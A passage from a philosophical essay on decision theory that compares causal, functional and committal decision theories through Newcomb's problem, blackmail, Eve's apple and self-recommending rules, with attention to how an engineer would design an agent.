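These simulations support the claim that a willingness to cooperate or one-box can spread when others can detect it. They are weaker evidence for installing FDT. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the signal shows which rule an agent follows, not what it will do. An agent that followed another rule but had the same policy as the FDT agents would send a different signal, and FDT agents would defect against it. By Yudkowsky and Soares's own standard, this gives FDT an unfair advantage. None of the three games includes a punisher or a blackmailer who makes mistakes.

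Topper also left out the rival that Schwarz recommends, a CDT agent "who cares what happens to others". Whether adding one would help Schwarz depends on whom the agent cares about. If it cares about every partner's payoff as much as its own, then cooperating is worth 14 to it against a cooperator and 11 against a defector, while defecting is worth 11 and 8. It therefore always cooperates, like the agents that averaged 3.1. If it cares only about partners whose signal matches its own, it will make the same choices as the FDT agents, and a population of such agents would do just as well. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* reaches the related conclusion that purely selfish preferences can fail to prevail when preferences evolve, and so can preferences for whatever is best for both players together.

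### The engineer has a decision rule too

So far the engineer has picked the design with the best expected result. That requires a way to work out what each design would bring about. Followers of CDT and FDT do this differently, so they can disagree about what to build.

Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the agent that a follower of CDT would write to face Newcomb's problem. If the predictor examined the agent after its maker finished the code, the agent takes one box, because the maker knew that the code would affect what the predictor saw. If she examined only the maker, before the code was finished, the agent takes both boxes, because the code could not affect a forecast she had already made.

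Suppose the engineer finishes the agent at nine o'clock, and it will then play Newcomb's problem once against each of two predictors who never err. The early predictor studied the engineer at eight and worked out what kind of agent he would build. The late predictor will inspect the finished agent at ten. An engineer who follows CDT builds an agent that takes both boxes from the early predictor and one box from the late predictor. The early predictor foresaw this, so the agent gets $1,000 from her game and $1,000,000 from the other. An engineer who follows FDT builds an agent that takes one box in both games and gets $2,000,000. The CDT engineer could reply that the early predictor had already left her opaque box empty, so taking only that box would just have lost his agent the $1,000.

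Soares and Fallenstein apply the same idea to blackmail. In a variant of their story about the market-crashing virus, the researcher has stolen the agent's original code. The agent can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. If the original code shows that the agent would rewrite itself to refuse, the researcher will give up. But a CDT agent doesn't think rewriting itself now can affect what the stolen copy shows, so it sees no reason to make itself refuse. The researcher can tell this from the code, and the agent ends up paying.

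Pruss's self-punishing agent has the same weakness if he decides by CDT. He would have to set his penalty before the theft, because afterwards he would expect the penalty only to make him worse off.

This matters for real designs if people form their expectations from a maker's habits or earlier products. Suppose a blackmailer has chosen his targets by studying last year's agents, which all paid. Changing this year's model won't prevent those threats unless the blackmailer is still choosing and will check again. FDT gives a different answer only if his forecast depended on how this engineer would reason about this choice, and a forecast based on last year's payments needn't.

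### Eve's apple and the power to bind

An engineer might try to avoid these difficulties by letting the agent bind itself. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne used a story about an apple to show how valuable this ability can be. Meacham (2009) retells the story in *Binding and Its Consequences* and disputes the lesson they drew from it.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half as big as the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1. But if she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, and expulsion is worth −10. No single piece changes whether she accepts finitely or infinitely many, so she does better to accept each one. She accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she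 would get almost the whole apple and stay in Eden.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne concluded that Eve's trouble comes from her inability to bind herself, not from standard decision theory. Meacham generalizes this as the *Binding Principle*: if a rule has strange results only for agents who can't bind themselves, those results don't count against the rule.

Meacham rejects the principle because an agent who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different decision. Telling Eve that she would be fine if she could bind herself is like telling her that she would be fine in some other situation. He accepts a weaker claim, that a bad result doesn't count against a rule if no rule could avoid it without binding. But this doesn't excuse CDT or EDT, because some rules do avoid Eve's disaster without binding.

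One of these is his *committal decision theory*, under which an agent does whatever she would have bound herself to do at the start. She scores each complete strategy by:

Σ *ic*(*w*, given the strategy) × *iu*(*w*)

Here *w* is a way the world might be, *ic* is how likely she would have thought it at the start, and *iu* is how much she valued it at the start. She then does what the best strategy specifies for her present situation. She doesn't need to have made a plan or a promise, or to have heard of Satan before he offered her the apple.

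People often ask Meacham why an agent should act on her old beliefs instead of her present ones. He replies that the objectors usually assume the point in dispute, that acting reasonably means maximizing expected value by one's present beliefs. The agent still uses what she has learned, because a strategy can recommend different acts for different evidence.

He admits that the theory has odd results of its own. In one example, an alcoholic likes the atmosphere of a bar but will probably drink if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the theory she should go. An engineer who made the same mistake would judge a design by how well it would do if it always worked as intended, ignoring what happens when it fails.

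The Binding Principle matters less to an engineer than whether to give the agent a way to bind itself. An engineer can add options that Eve lacked, for instance by letting an agent lock part of its own code. Schwarz has some sympathy with the view that an ideally rational agent would need this ability, though he adds that a bound agent merely carries out its plan. The engineer may not mind that, but a lock covers only the situations that somebody foresaw, and it will hold even if the threat turns out to be one the agent should have given in to.

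### Should a rule recommend itself?

The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a rule for a series of decisions is itself a decision, so we can ask what each rule would recommend for that choice. Meacham calls a rule *self-recommending* from a given point of view if it rates its followers' behaviour at least as highly as any other strategy.

He doesn't expect this from a rule in every case. If an agent knows that she will forget something important, that her values will change, or that she won't manage to follow the rule, it might be sensible for her to want to behave differently later, even if nothing is wrong with the rule. But CDT and EDT also fail in cases with none of these complications. By CDT's own standard, Eve would do better with a rule that made her stop after a hundred pieces. People who face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes would do better, by EDT's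 own standard, with a rule of always taking only one box.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this counts heavily against CDT. Under CDT, an agent should stop using CDT for future problems but keep using it where others have already made their predictions. They say we can praise such a theory for revealing its own flaws, but it isn't a strong candidate for the true account of rational choice.

No rule can recommend itself everywhere, however. Suppose a follower of FDT learns that Schwarz's punisher will examine her tomorrow, and she can change her rule tonight. FDT will advise her to change it. Yudkowsky and Soares would call the punisher unfair, but that limits the requirement to fair problems, and the two sides disagree about which problems are fair. Passing the test also proves little, because a rule that rated every strategy by how closely it matched the rule would always recommend itself, however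 foolish its advice.

The test is more useful for engineering. If an agent can rewrite its own code and its rule advises it to adopt a different rule, the agent that does the work may not be the one the engineer tested. An agent with a self-recommending rule has no such reason to change. Neither does a proud agent, at least while its pride makes it want to stay proud. But an agent that only has a lock on top of ordinary CDT will want to break the lock as soon as a threat gets past it.

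### Choosing commitments or choosing acts

Schwarz describes how someone might start by binding themselves and end up with a theory like FDT. They first think they should bind themselves to one-boxing, in case they ever meet the predictor. They then extend this to whatever choices successful agents make. Finally, they decide they don't need to act blindly, because they can deliberate directly about what a successful agent would be disposed to do. Topper calls the end of this process "costless commitment", since a follower of FDT doesn't have to arrange her commitments beforehand.

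This suggests that both sides may be right, CDT about which act is best once the letter has arrived and FDT about which commitments are worth having. On this view, a refuser who receives a letter by mistake doesn't have to believe she can prevent a letter she is already holding. She made a good commitment, has been very unlucky, and keeps the commitment anyway. Parfit could accept almost all of this, but he would add that keeping the commitment is now irrational.

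Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept this division. They think the correct theory should be the one we would want people we love to follow, and that even followers of CDT would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. On this view, a good standard for designing an agent is also a standard of rationality, so CDT has no separate question to answer.

That argument is strongest when the daughter's aims are fixed and the people around her respond only to what she would do. But the engineer's test ranks complete designs, including the agent's values and any power to bind itself. Hearing that the daughter was proud and followed CDT might be as good as hearing that she followed FDT, and better if someone nearby was punishing followers of FDT. If two designs with different rules do equally well, their success can't show which rule is correct. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer, as James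 did, that only the rule should vary in the comparison. This is a reasonable way to compare rules, but it excludes changes to the agent's values or its power to bind itself, which a sensible engineer or parent would consider.

The reconciliation has a problem too, because it doesn't give FDT's answer in every case. If people make commitments for their effects, they have no reason to make one about a forecast that has already been made. They will take both boxes if the predictor studied them yesterday, but only one if the predictor will study them tomorrow. Arbital's agent does the same. A follower of FDT takes one box in both cases, and she can't defend her choice in the first case just by saying that commitments are useful.
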